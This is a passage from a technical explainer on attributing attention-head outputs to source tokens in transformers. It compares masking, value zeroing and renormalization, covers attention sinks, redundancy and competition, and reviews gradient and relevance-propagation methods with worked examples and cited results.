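The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose two tokens with the same value vector v have a weight of 0.45 each, and a third token with a zero value has a weight of 0.1. The output is 0.9 v. Masking one of the pair leaves (0.45/0.55) v = 0.82 v, a drop of 0.08 v, and masking both leaves nothing. Masking the two tokens one at a time and adding the drops gives a total effect of only 0.16 v, even though the pair supplies the entire output.

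The same identity covers sets of tokens. Let w be the total weight of the removed tokens, r the weighted average of their value vectors, and m the weighted average of the values that remain. Then z = w r + (1 − w) m, and masking the whole set changes the output by

w (m − r) = w / (1 − w) × (z − r)

The sum of the score gradients for a set of tokens is w (r − z), so the effect of masking the set is minus that sum divided by 1 − w. The effects of masking each token alone don't add up to this joint effect, because each is divided by its own 1 − a_j instead of 1 − w. For B and C, the gradients sum to (0.455, −0.07), and dividing by −0.65 gives (−0.7, 0.108). One pass over the recorded weights and values is therefore enough to calculate the effect of masking any set of tokens in a single head, without trying each combination separately.

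Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, use the set version to study how many tokens a head needs to keep. They compare two ways of dropping the rest. Their "deletion" is weight zeroing, and their renormalization gives the same weights as masking. With each error defined as the original output minus the altered one, they get

- weight zeroing error: w r
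- renormalization error: w (r − m)

Suppose the dropped tokens have total attention weight w, and r and m are the attention-weighted averages of the dropped and kept value vectors. Dropping the tokens without rescaling gives an error of w r, while rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives an error of w(r − m). Adding b to every value vector therefore adds w b to the first error and leaves the second unchanged. Rescaling brings the output closer to the original only if r − m is shorter than r, which is equivalent to r · m > ½ ‖m‖². The component of r along m must therefore be more than half the length of m.

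In the example head, rescaling can reduce or increase the error. Dropping B alone gives an error of norm 0.40 without rescaling and 0.33 with it, because C supplies the same content. Dropping S gives 0 without rescaling and 1.09 with it. Dropping B and C together gives 0.70 without rescaling and 0.71 with it, so rescaling no longer helps when no similar token is left. Mudarisov and colleagues also compare dropping tokens with and without rescaling in real language models, where the better choice varies too.

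The case of identical tokens can be extended to a whole text in which every token has the same value vector. Suppose a simple classifier predicts the answer from the head's output, with a logit proportional to the output's norm. Let that logit be 4 with full attention, which gives the right answer a probability of 98%. Suppose also that we accept a loss increase of 0.1, which lowers this probability to about 89%. If 1,000 tokens share the weight equally, weight zeroing must keep 520 of them to stay within this limit. With rescaling, any single token is enough because it reproduces the original output exactly. The number of tokens a head seems to need can thus grow with the length of the text even though the text contains no additional information.

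Additive explanations run into the same difficulty. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proposes SLALOM, a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to the predictions of the network being explained). SLALOM assigns each token a value and an importance score, where an additive model assigns only one number. The importance scores go through a softmax across all tokens. A token on its own contributes its full value, and in longer inputs its share depends on the other tokens. This makes SLALOM a small version of an attention head, with single numbers in place of the value vectors, so the masking identity applies to it directly.

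The linear model that Wei and colleagues fit in AttriCoT is additive too. Adding runs with two units deleted at once almost always improved it slightly in their tests, but an additive model still can't represent an interaction. If two units repeat the same fact, the fitted coefficients are a compromise between the effects of deleting one and deleting both. Wei and colleagues list the limited expressiveness of linear equations as a weakness of their method.

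### Replacing a token

Counterfactual replacement changes both the weight and the value of source j. Call the new ones a′ and v′, and write a, v and m for a_j, v_j and m_j. The other scores and values stay fixed, so the average of the others is still m, and the new output is a′ v′ + (1 − a′) m. Subtracting the old output gives

a′ v′ − a v − (a′ − a) m

which rearranges into three terms:

a (v′ − v) + (a′ − a)(v − m) + (a′ − a)(v′ − v)

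The first term is the change in content multiplied by the old weight. The second is the change in weight multiplied by the old content, including the weight that other tokens lose or gain. The third is nonzero only when both content and weight change. The formula has the same form as the expression for how a change passes from one layer to the next, A ΔH + ΔA H + ΔA ΔH.

Suppose the replacement for B has a score of 2.77 instead of 1.39. Its exponential is then 16, so the weight rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The value changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the average of the others stays at (0.375, 0.25).

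| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content at the old weight | 0.20 × (−2, 2) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Weight at the old content | 0.30 × (1.625, −0.25) | (0.4875, −0.075) |
| Both together | 0.30 × (−2, 2) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| Total | | (−0.5125, 0.925) |

The new output is (0.1875, 1.125). The joint term is the largest of the three. An experiment that swaps only the value vector, as Amirzadeh and colleagues did, measures the first term. Here that term accounts for most of the change in the first coordinate but less than half of the change in the second.

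*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the attention weights fixed in its replacement experiments on a robot-control model. The experiments replace a token's value vector with one from a different observation, rescaled to the original's length so that only the direction changes. This isolates a still narrower part of the first term.

Because of the joint term, the total cannot be divided uniquely between the value and the weight. If the value changes first, its effect is (−0.4, 0.4), and the weight then adds (−0.1125, 0.525). If the weight changes first, its effect is (0.4875, −0.075), and the value then adds (−1, 1). Both orders reach the same output. One could give half of the joint term to each, but nothing in the head's computation favors that rule. Reporting the three terms separately avoids choosing a rule.

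In the earlier replacement example, where B's value became (−2, 0) and its weight fell to 0.11, the three terms for the first coordinate are −0.8, −0.14 and 0.36. The joint term, 0.36, is positive because the new negative value counts for less than it would have at B's old weight.

Masking and value zeroing are special cases of the formula. Masking sets a′ = 0, so the first and third terms cancel and leave a (m − v) for any v′. Value zeroing sets a′ = a and v′ = 0, so only the first term remains, and it equals −a v.

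### Fixed inputs to one head

All these formulas hold for one head whose queries, keys and values stay fixed, except for those of the token being changed. Heads in the same layer don't affect each other, so the change in a whole attention layer's output is the sum of the changes in its heads, each calculated with that head's own a_j and m_j. This sum is exactly the change in what the layer adds to the residual stream. The next layer normalization and feedforward layer are not linear, so the effect on their outputs has to be calculated by running them on the changed residual stream.

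In later layers, the queries, keys and values also change, so the formulas hold there only if they use the weights and values that the layer computes from the altered input. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore restrict their error formulas to fixed incoming activations. Zheng and colleagues keep all queries, keys and values unchanged when they measure the local effect of masking the first token.

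## When the split and the ablation disagree in real models

The fixed-weight split attributes a_j v_j to token j. Masking j removes that term and also adds a_j m_j, because the softmax redistributes j's weight over the other tokens. Here m_j is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The relative difference between the two answers therefore depends on the length of m_j compared with that of v_j. Both vectors can be computed from one run of the model.

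### A check from one forward pass

For one head and one destination position, record the weights, the value vectors and the head output z. Then, for each source j, compute m_j = (z − a_j v_j) / (1 − a_j) and the ratio

‖m_j‖ / ‖v_j‖

The ratio gives the size of the disagreement as a fraction of the token's own piece. At 0.1, the two answers differ by a tenth of the piece, which rarely matters. At 1, the missing term is as long as the piece itself. A high ratio on a token with a tiny weight does little harm, so it helps to compute a_j ‖m_j‖ as well, which is the disagreement in the units of the output. In the example head the check gives:

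| Source token | Weight | ‖v_j‖ | ‖m_j‖ | Ratio | a_j ‖m_j‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0 | 1.82 | infinite | 1.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Token j's own score doesn't affect the ratio. A higher score lengthens the piece and the missing term by the same factor, because m_j averages only the other tokens.

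For a token with a small weight, m_j is almost equal to z. For D, their lengths are 0.74 and 0.73. Most tokens in a long text have tiny weights, so for them the check in effect compares each value vector with the head output. If a head puts most of its weight on a sink, its output is short, and the tokens that supply it pass the check easily. If a head spreads its weight over tokens with similar values, its output is about as long as those values, and almost every token fails the check.

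Comparing lengths can miss a disagreement along one direction, so for a single logit it is better to compare the projections u · v_j and u · m_j. With u = (0, 1), the projection of B's value is 0 and the projection of m_B is 0.25. The split therefore attributes nothing to B along u, but masking B raises the output along u by 0.05.

Terms from different heads can cancel, so the check for a whole layer sums the pieces a_j v_j over the heads, sums the missing terms a_j m_j, and compares the two sums. For a phrase, the average value of its tokens replaces v_j, and the average value of the remaining tokens replaces m_j. The check covers only the layer where the masking happens, not how later layers would change their attention in response.

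### Sinks, redundancy and takeover

Large disagreements arise in three main ways, and the table has an example of each. The sink is token S of the example head. The redundant token is one of ten mentions of the same name. Each mention has weight 0.08 and value (1, 0), and a start token with a zero value has the remaining 0.20. In the takeover, token F has weight 0.90 and value (1, 0), its competitor G has weight 0.08 and value (0, 3), and a start token with a zero value has the remaining 0.02.

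| Pattern | Weight of the removed token | Original output | Output after zeroing its value | Output after masking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | (0.70, 0.20) | (0.70, 0.20) | (1.75, 0.50) |
| Redundancy | 0.08 | (0.80, 0) | (0.72, 0) | (0.78, 0) |
| Takeover | 0.90 | (0.90, 0.24) | (0, 0.24) | (0, 2.40) |

If a sink's value is exactly zero, masking it multiplies the output's length by 1 / (1 − a_j) without changing its direction, so an m_j that is parallel to z and much longer indicates a sink. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "sink" in 2023 in work on running language models over long streams of text.

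Attention sinks make this disagreement common in current models. In the six models that Zhou and colleagues measured, the last position on average gives most of its weight to the first token and itself. If the first token has 70% of a head's weight and a zero value, masking it multiplies the head's output by 3.3. Ranking tokens by masking effect would therefore put the first token at the top in many heads, while ranking them by norm would put it near the bottom. Both rankings are correct, because the first token contributes almost nothing to the head's output but keeps that output's norm small.

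A redundant source has a value vector close to m_j in both length and direction. In the example, the ratio is 0.78. Zeroing one mention's value lowers the first coordinate by 0.08, but masking it lowers that coordinate by only 0.017, because the other nine mentions take most of the freed weight. The split attributes 4.6 times as much to the mention as masking does.

A large component shared by all the value vectors can also produce a large split term and a small ablation effect. The other tokens in the head distinguish this case from redundancy, because redundancy brings v_j close to m_j only for tokens that repeat each other, while a shared component does so for nearly every token.

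In a takeover, one competitor holds most of the weight that remains after a token is removed. When F is removed, G's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.80, and the second coordinate of the output grows tenfold although F contributed nothing to it. The sign of a takeover is an m_j that is about as long as v_j, points in a different direction, and is close to one other token's value vector. The masked output correctly shows what the head would write without F, but it is a poor guide to what F supplied because most of the change is G's content.

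### Keeping only a few tokens per head

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling in whole models. At every destination position, in every head and layer, they kept only the N source tokens with the highest attention weights and set the other weights to zero. They left the kept weights unchanged, so the procedure is weight zeroing applied to all the other tokens at once. They chose the tokens anew in each layer from the altered activations, didn't retrain the models, and measured the rise in average prediction loss. They reported the smallest N they found that kept this rise within a chosen limit.

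They did this for nine models on 50 passages of 1,024 tokens each from OpenWebText (web pages) and another 50 from WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). They also tried ranking the tokens by the norm of the weighted value, measured before the output matrix is applied, instead of by the weight. The table gives the N needed to keep the loss within 5% of the full model's.

| Model | OpenWebText, by weight | OpenWebText, by norm | WikiText, by weight | WikiText, by norm |
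|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 39 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 227 | 195 | 195 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 60 | 101 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 32 | 31 | 40 | 39 |

Most models need a few dozen tokens or fewer per head, but Gemma-7B needs about a fifth of the passage. Llama-2-7B is the only model where choosing tokens by norm gives a clearly better set than choosing them by weight.

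For three of the models, Mudarisov and colleagues repeated the test on OpenWebText with the kept weights rescaled to sum to one. This gives the same weights as masking all the other tokens, so the comparison shows what redistribution does in a working model:

| Model | Ranking | 5% limit, not rescaled | 5% limit, rescaled | 10% limit, not rescaled | 10% limit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
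| Qwen-2.5-7B | By weight | 33 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | By norm | 31 | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-7B | By weight | 226 | 7 | 206 | 4 |
| Gemma-7B | By norm | 227 | 11 | 205 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | By weight | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | By norm | 14 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

Gemma-7B needs 226 tokens per head without rescaling and 7 with it. The weights set to zero matter to this model mostly through their total, which rescaling the remaining weights can restore. A researcher who zeroed those weights would conclude that Gemma-7B depends on a long tail of weakly attended tokens, while one who masked the tokens would conclude that it depends on only a few per head.

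The effect seems to be concentrated. When Mudarisov and colleagues limited one layer of Gemma-7B at a time to 128 tokens per head, limiting the first layer raised the loss by 70.9%. Limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1%, but the two tests used different numbers of passages, so dividing the figures wouldn't give that head's share. A first-layer head that averages over hundreds of tokens with similar values would behave this way, although they didn't examine that head's value vectors. Gemma-2-9B needs only 12 tokens without rescaling, so the behavior isn't shared by the whole Gemma family.

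Rescaling reduced the number of tokens needed in all six comparisons that ranked tokens by weight, though only by a factor of about two in Qwen and Mistral. When tokens were ranked by norm, rescaling helped less in Qwen, made no difference in Mistral at the 5% limit, and raised the number Mistral needed from 9 to 11 at the 10% limit. After rescaling, ranking by norm took more tokens than ranking by weight in every model at both limits.

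Attention sinks could explain this. Ranking by norm can drop a token with a large weight and a short value vector, which barely changes the output while the other weights stay fixed. Renormalizing then redistributes that large weight to the kept tokens and inflates the output. Ranking by weight keeps the sink, so renormalizing redistributes less weight. Mudarisov and colleagues don't report which tokens each ranking dropped, so this explanation is a guess.

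They note that the runs with and without rescaling come from separate evaluations, and that they couldn't verify that both used the same passages and numerical settings because they lacked the earlier run's per-document records. Such a mismatch could hardly explain Gemma-7B's drop from 226 to 7, since the choice of text collection moves its figure only between 195 and 226. But Mistral's other figures vary by one or two tokens between collections, so I wouldn't put any weight on the size of its rise from 9 to 11.

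Whether longer texts require more tokens also depends on redistribution. Without rescaling, increasing the text length eightfold, from 256 to 2,048 tokens, raised the required N by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6 in three models, although the prediction targets were the same. The full models also predicted better with longer text, so some of the extra tokens may carry useful information.

To separate this from competition, Mudarisov and colleagues used BABILong, a benchmark that hides a short fact in unrelated background text and asks a question about it. They kept the fact the same and increased the background from none to 4,000 tokens. On average over four models, the fact's share of the attention weight fell to 0.435 of its initial value. The table gives the N that kept the loss on the answer within 0.10 nats of the full model's, which corresponds to about a 10% fall in the probability of the right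 answer:

| Model | No background, not rescaled | 4,000 tokens, not rescaled | No background, rescaled | 4,000 tokens, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 760 | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | more than 256 | 8 | 16 |

With rescaling, most of the growth disappears, though Gemma-7B's requirement still rose from 8 to 32 when the limit was 0.20 nats. The full models' accuracy also fell as the background grew, by 18 points in Gemma and 23 in Qwen, so a small N at 4,000 tokens may preserve a rather poor answer.

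These experiments remove many low-weight tokens together in every layer. They show that the total weight matters in real models, but they don't measure how far the split and masking differ for any one token.

### Competition in a one-layer model

Redistribution also limits what a list of separate token effects can describe. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer transformer without feedforward layers as a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". The learned matrices give the strength of each skip-trigram directly, but a list of these strengths doesn't fully describe the model, because softmax makes the attention weight on each token depend on the other tokens in the context.

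Some tasks can't be solved by adding a fixed contribution from each source token. Suppose the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last character at Q. The answer is T if A comes with C or B comes with D, and F otherwise. Suppose also that each token before Q adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and write A, B, C and D for these amounts. To get every string right, A + C and B + D must be positive, and A + D and B + C must be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to A + B + C + D, which can't be both positive and negative. A constant contribution from Q doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

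Two attention heads solve the problem easily by using competition:

| Source token | Score in head 1 | What head 1 adds | Score in head 2 | What head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very low | Nothing | Very high | Nothing |
| B | Very high | Nothing | Very low | Nothing |
| C | Medium | Raises T | Medium | Raises F |
| D | Medium | Raises F | Medium | Raises T |
| Q | Very low | Nothing | Very low | Nothing |

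For the input ACQ, head 1 reads C and raises T. Head 2 puts all its weight on A and adds nothing. If the string had started with B, the heads would have swapped roles and the answer would have been F.

The split attributes the whole answer on ACQ to C and nothing to A, and zeroing A's value changes nothing. Masking A does change something. Head 2 then reads C and raises F, which cancels what head 1 adds and leaves the model undecided. That is the right response, since C alone doesn't determine the answer. The one-pass check also flags A in head 2, where A has nearly all the weight, a value of zero and an m_A that raises F. (With a weight this close to one, m_A has to come from recomputing the softmax.)

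A language model could use the same mechanism on a larger scale. For example, a head that promotes nouns related to earlier nouns in news articles could switch off in program code by attending strongly to programming keywords whose value vectors add nothing. The list of skip-trigrams would contain the related nouns, but no single entry would show that the head does nothing in code.

Defenders of the skip-trigram description accept the example and call it competition between skip-trigrams. They compare attention scores to binding affinities in molecular biology. An affinity correctly describes how strongly one protein tends to bind another, even though a protein with a higher affinity can block the binding. On this view, the table of scores accurately describes the mechanism, but readers have to remember that its entries interact.

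I think both sides are right about the mathematics. The scores and values, together with the softmax, determine the head's output. But we can't read the effect of a single entry off the table of scores and values, because that effect depends on which other tokens are in the text. The practical disagreement is over whether we can say we understand a parameter before we know which competing tokens usually appear with it.

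### Absence and counting rules in GPT-2

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such competition in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The researchers then tried to write rules, based on earlier features, for when each output feature is active.

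The simplest rules are skip-grams, in which an earlier token and the current token together activate the output feature. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, with worse results in later layers. Their test was lenient because it compared only the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations against prefixes with zero activation. It omitted the cases in between, where a competing token might have weakened a feature without switching it off.

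An absence rule describes a distractor, a feature that competes for attention and weakens an output feature. For each output feature, the search started with the input feature that promotes it most and the current-token feature that attends to that input most strongly. It then looked for a third feature that gets a higher attention score from the same current token but pushes the output feature down. For example, one output feature becomes active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws weight away from "://" and the output feature weakens, so the feature tracks web addresses that don't contain "twitter".

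It is unclear how common these rules are, because Friedman and colleagues give the share of features with a distractor as over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different parts of their paper. A feature's distractor also may not interfere often, since only 5 to 25% of the examples with the skip-gram pattern contained one.

To test the effect directly, they took examples from the first layer and put one to four copies of a word that triggers the distractor in front of the text. The output feature's activation fell as they added copies. This is good evidence that the distractor suppresses the feature, but the fall has two sources. By definition, their distractors have a negative projection onto the output feature, and the split shows that contribution. The distractor also takes weight from the promoting token, and only this part of the fall is an effect of redistribution. Adding words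 at the front also moves every later token to a new position, which may affect the scores. Their definition excludes distractors whose value adds nothing, like A and B in the one-layer example, so the search may miss cases where the suppression comes only from redistribution.

Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A head can count in this way by letting repeated tokens compete with a start token. If the start token's exponentiated score is 12, as in the example head, and each mention has 4, the combined weight on n mentions is 4n / (4n + 12):

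| Mentions | Combined weight | Increase from the last mention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With three mentions of equal value, the split gives each a third of the combined weight, or 0.167. Masking one lowers the combined weight by only 0.10. That 0.167 is the average of the three increases in combined weight from adding the mentions one at a time, so here the split is a fair way to divide the credit, even though it overstates the effect of removing any one mention.

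### When later attention patterns hardly matter

Coupling through the softmax is often weak in practice. Two sets of experiments give a rough estimate of its strength by freezing attention patterns in later layers and comparing the result with a run in which the model recomputes them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another input. Their main comparison uses whole-state patching, which replaces the entire residual-stream vector. The paired inputs differ in a detail such as the sentiment of a review or whether a noun is singular or plural. They measured how far the patch moved the model toward the other input's answer, first with attention free to change, and then with every later attention pattern frozen as it was in the original run.

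The experiment covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. With attention frozen, whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its effect, summed over all combinations. Most of the effect passed from one layer to the next through ΔH, the change in what the heads read, and little through ΔA, the change in where they attend.

Freezing attention removed much more of the effect when only a learned part of the vector was patched. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the other input's answer, and freezing attention removed 0.39 of the summed effect of these directions. In a movie review, patching the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B along the learned direction moved the answer 0.86 of the way to that of the other review, but only 0.09 of the way with attention frozen. Patching along the learned direction had raised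 the last word's attention to the verb, which patching the whole vector hardly did. How much coupling matters thus depends on how much the intervention changes the attention weights.

This makes 0.90 a doubtful guide to masking. Whole-state patching replaces one word's vector with that of a similar word in the same place, so the heads' attention weights should change little, whereas masking removes all of a token's weight. The sum also includes vectors in late layers, where few attention layers remain to be frozen. It may hide individual tasks in which attention patterns matter a lot. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't mask any source tokens, so their result doesn't cover how a head redistributes its weight when it loses one.

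The other comparison offers much less evidence. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) asked why small language models become worse at predicting human reading times late in training. They ablated attention heads one at a time in two ways. In full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let later layers recompute their attention. In pattern-preserving ablation, they also set the output to zero but froze the attention patterns to those of a normal run. They state that the two methods gave similar results, but they give no figures and report only the pattern-preserving results.

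Switching off a whole head leaves no weight to redistribute inside it, so the comparison tests only whether later heads' attention depends on its output. Some of the agreement is automatic because one of the five models has a single layer. It has no later attention to freeze, so the two methods are identical. Another has two layers. The comparison is more informative for the remaining three, which are Pythia models with up to 24 layers. But the study measures the change in how well a model's word probabilities predict reading times over a whole collection of texts, and this average could stay the same even if attention shifted substantially on particular sentences.

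## Attribution methods that send credit through the softmax

A source token can change a head's output through its score alone, by drawing weight toward itself or leaving more for the other tokens. Methods that freeze the attention weights give it no credit for this. Several other methods carry credit back through the softmax to the scores, and then to the queries and keys.

### Crediting a score by its gradient

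One way to credit a score is by how much the output would change if the score rose slightly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a whole model. It starts from the unembedding vector of the token being explained and carries it backward layer by layer, giving every position in every layer its own target vector. The credit is the dot product of this target with a token's embedding or a component's output. LTP needs one forward pass and one backward pass, however many tokens or components there are.

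Let u be the target vector at a head's output. LTP passes it back along three paths. The value path holds the weights fixed and gives source j the projected piece of the fixed-weight split, a_j (u · v_j). The query and key paths both start from

a_j (u · v_j − u · z)

This is the gradient of the projected output with respect to the score s_j. For the example head with u = (1, 0), the two kinds of term are:

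| Source token | Value term | Score term |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| D | 0 | −0.035 |

S and D have negative score terms because they hold attention weight that would otherwise go to B and C. The score terms sum to zero.

A score is a dot product of a query and a key, so LTP multiplies the score term by the key to get a target for the query, and by the query to get a target for the key. The head's output is a product of the weights and the values, so crediting both in full would count the output twice. When combining the three paths, Jantsch and colleagues therefore give the value path a share of one half and the query and key paths a quarter each.

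Nothing in the model determines these shares. When Jantsch and colleagues varied the share for values (and for the corresponding path through the feedforward layers), their ranking of input tokens was best at 50 to 70%, and their ranking of heads and neurons was best at about 20%. The even split is a compromise between the two uses.

The token rankings were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token embeddings with zero vectors. Each figure below is the area under the curve of the correct answer's probability when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, minus the area when those tokens are removed, so higher is better.

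| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |

LTP came first on all three, though plain attention weights nearly matched it on reading comprehension. Its lead over DePass, which freezes the attention weights, doesn't show how much the score paths help, because the two methods also treat the feedforward layers differently. On the long reading-comprehension texts, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

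Jantsch and colleagues checked LTP more directly by comparing it with exact activation patching, scoring all 1,024 of the model's heads with both methods on 200 name-completion prompts of the "Alice and Bob" kind. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in the top 20 of both. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attributed to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

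### When attention is saturated

A gradient describes small changes, and for the softmax this becomes a serious limit when a weight is close to zero or one. Since z mixes v_j with the average of the others, the score gradient equals

a_j (1 − a_j) (v_j − m_j)

The factor a_j (1 − a_j) is largest, at 0.25, when the weight a_j is one half, and it shrinks toward zero as a_j approaches 0 or 1. Researchers call attention saturated when the weights are so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores hardly change them.

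Suppose a head has two sources, F with value 1 and weight 0.99, and G with value 0 and weight 0.01. If some change lowers F's score by 6, the gradient predicts that the output falls by 0.06, but F's weight falls to 0.20 and the output drops by 0.79. A head that attends strongly to one token can therefore appear not to depend on the information that made it attend there. The gradient also underestimates the effect of raising the score of a token that the head ignores. If F's weight were 0.001 and its score rose by 10, the gradient would predict a rise of 0.01 in the output, but F's weight would rise to 0.96.

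This affects attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that multiplies the gradient at each activation by the activation's difference between two inputs. For queries and keys, AtP*, a variant that Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the query or key from the other input into the head, computes the new scores, and runs them through the softmax. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient at those weights. If the values stay fixed, the head's output is linear in the weights, so there is no error inside the head. For F, this gives the correct drop of 0.79. The method still approximates the later layers linearly.

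Integrated gradients handles saturation differently, by averaging the gradient along a path. If F's score starts equal to G's and rises to its observed lead of 4.6, F's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.99. The average slope along this path is 0.107, about eleven times the slope at the end, and multiplying this average by 4.6 gives the full rise of 0.49. The result depends on where the path starts.

LTP uses neither remedy inside attention heads, and Jantsch and colleagues warn that it may do worse where the computation is strongly nonlinear. They do avoid the model's final softmax, which turns logits into next-token probabilities, because its gradient vanishes when the model is confident. LTP explains a logit instead, so it misses components that help an answer only by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

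### Explaining one attention weight

The methods above explain an output, while another approach explains why a head attended to a particular token. For example, the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues break an attention score into terms for pairs of features. These terms, together with those for a bias and a leftover error, add up exactly to the score.

Such terms can reveal mechanisms that a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced the difference to two groups of heads. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention scores in one group and lowered them in the other, and pairing it with "red" did the reverse. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to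 "No".

QK attributions stop before the softmax, so a pair of features that adds 3 to the score of every source gets a large term at every source but doesn't change any attention weight. Kamath and colleagues also compute the terms for the competing positions, including the negative ones, but they have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

Heads also compensate for one another. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. Breaking down a single head's scores would not show this.

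ACC++, the method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, goes through the softmax to the weight itself. To find what drives it from the destination side, the method works in four steps:

1. Choose a head, a destination position and a source token that the head attends to.
2. Write the destination's residual-stream vector as the sum of what the embedding and all earlier heads and feedforward layers added.
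3. Split each of these contributions along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to, found by a singular value decomposition (a standard way of breaking a matrix into paired directions). Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal, with one contribution to the score of every source.
4. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients on the attention weight, remove the highest-ranked one, recompute the weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.

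A similar procedure covers signals on the source side. The fourth step uses the whole row of scores because a signal can raise a token's score and still lower its weight. Suppose one signal adds 1 to B's score in the example head and 3 to S's. Removing the signal lowers B's score but raises B's weight from 0.20 to 0.24, because S's score falls by more. A method that ranked signals only by their effect on B's score would wrongly credit this one with raising B's weight.

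The earlier version, ACC, used a linear stand-in for the softmax. The table compares the average size of the circuits that the two versions traced. Nodes are model components, and edges are the signals between them. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name and choosing a pronoun of the right gender.

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
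| Names, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronouns, GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

Franco and colleagues conclude that many of ACC's components were spurious. In the smaller circuits, removing the selected signals still brings the weight below the threshold, as their criterion requires. But ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly than ACC did, so the softmax doesn't account for the whole reduction. Greedy removal may also miss redundant causes, since it stops once the weight falls below the threshold.

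### Two rules for relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a logit and passes it back through the network as a quantity called relevance. Under its conservation principle, the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit. In a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. An attention head multiplies weights by values, so LRP needs a separate rule for dividing relevance between them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two such rules.

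In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a rule now often called CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. If the head output z has relevance u · z, source j receives a_j (u · v_j), which is again the projected fixed-weight split.

Achtibat and colleagues proposed the second, AttnLRP, in 2024. It gives half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the weight, so the weight a_j receives

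R_j = ½ a_j (u · v_j)

To get from the weights to the scores, AttnLRP multiplies each score by its gradient through the softmax:

relevance of s_j = s_j (R_j − a_j (R_1 + … + R_n)) = ½ s_j a_j (u · v_j − u · z)

The last factors are LTP's score term. The half-and-half rule then divides the score's relevance between the query and the key. Jantsch and colleagues took their treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP.

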